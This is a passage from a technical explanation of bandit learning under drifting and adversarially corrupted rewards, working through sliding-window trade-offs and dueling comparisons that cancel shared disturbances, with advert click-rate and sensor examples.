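Suppose the click rate falls steadily by an amount ρ per play. The average of the last w plays lags behind the current rate by about ρw/2. Adding the possible shift from corruption gives

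ρw/2 + C/w

which is smallest at w = √(2C/ρ), where it equals √(2Cρ). For a budget of 50 and a fall of one percentage point per 1,000 plays, the best window is about 3,200 plays and the possible error is about 0.03. A longer window adds more error from drift than it removes from corruption.

Drift continues between plays, so it adds more error to estimates of rarely played actions. If the learner shows the same advert in only one round in ten, the click rate falls ten times as far between plays. The best window then shrinks to 1,000 plays, and the possible error rises to 0.1.

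### When the corruption affects every action equally

Some disturbances change the rewards of all actions by the same amount. Suppose two adverts have click rates of 40% and 35% in the morning, and both rates are ten points lower in the evening. A learner that shows the better advert only in the evening and the other only in the morning will measure 30% and 35%, and will choose the worse advert however many times it shows each one.

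In *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, Kirschner and Krause (2021) solve this problem by estimating the difference between two actions instead of their separate rewards. The learner plays both actions in two rounds, in random order, and subtracts one reward from the other. With one round in the morning and one in the evening, the expected difference is 40 − 25 = 15 points in one order and 30 − 35 = −5 points in the other. These average to 5 points, which is the true gap.

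Randomizing the order works for any pair of disturbances, provided the adversary fixes both before the learner chooses the order. It turns the bias into mean-zero noise, which repetition can average out. The total corruption can therefore grow in proportion to T while regret still grows more slowly than T.

Kirschner and Krause also give a version that needs only one play per comparison. The learner tosses a fair coin to choose between actions A and B, observes a reward y, and records 2y if it played A or −2y if it played B. If the disturbance in that round is b, the average record is

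½ × 2(μ(A) + b) − ½ × 2(μ(B) + b) = μ(A) − μ(B)

With one play, the disturbance again cancels, and the adversary has to fix it only before that play. But the records can be very noisy. The variance of a two-play comparison is at most D² + 2σ², where D is the largest change between the two disturbances in a pair. With one play, the variance is at most 4(b² + σ²), where b is now the largest possible disturbance. For a sensor with noise σ = 1 and an offset of up to 10 that changes by at most 1 between readings, these limits are 3 and 404. Even counting the two rounds each two-play comparison takes, the one-play method could need about 67 times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

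Comparing two actions removes a disturbance only if it adds the same amount to both. If evening traffic halves every click rate, two adverts with rates of 40% and 35% fall to 20% and 17.5%, and the gap between them also halves. If a bot attacks only one advert, the lost clicks look like a real difference between the two. Comparisons also offer no protection against an adversary who can corrupt their results directly. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) gives an algorithm for that case which does not need to know the amount of corruption, but its regret rises as the corruption increases.
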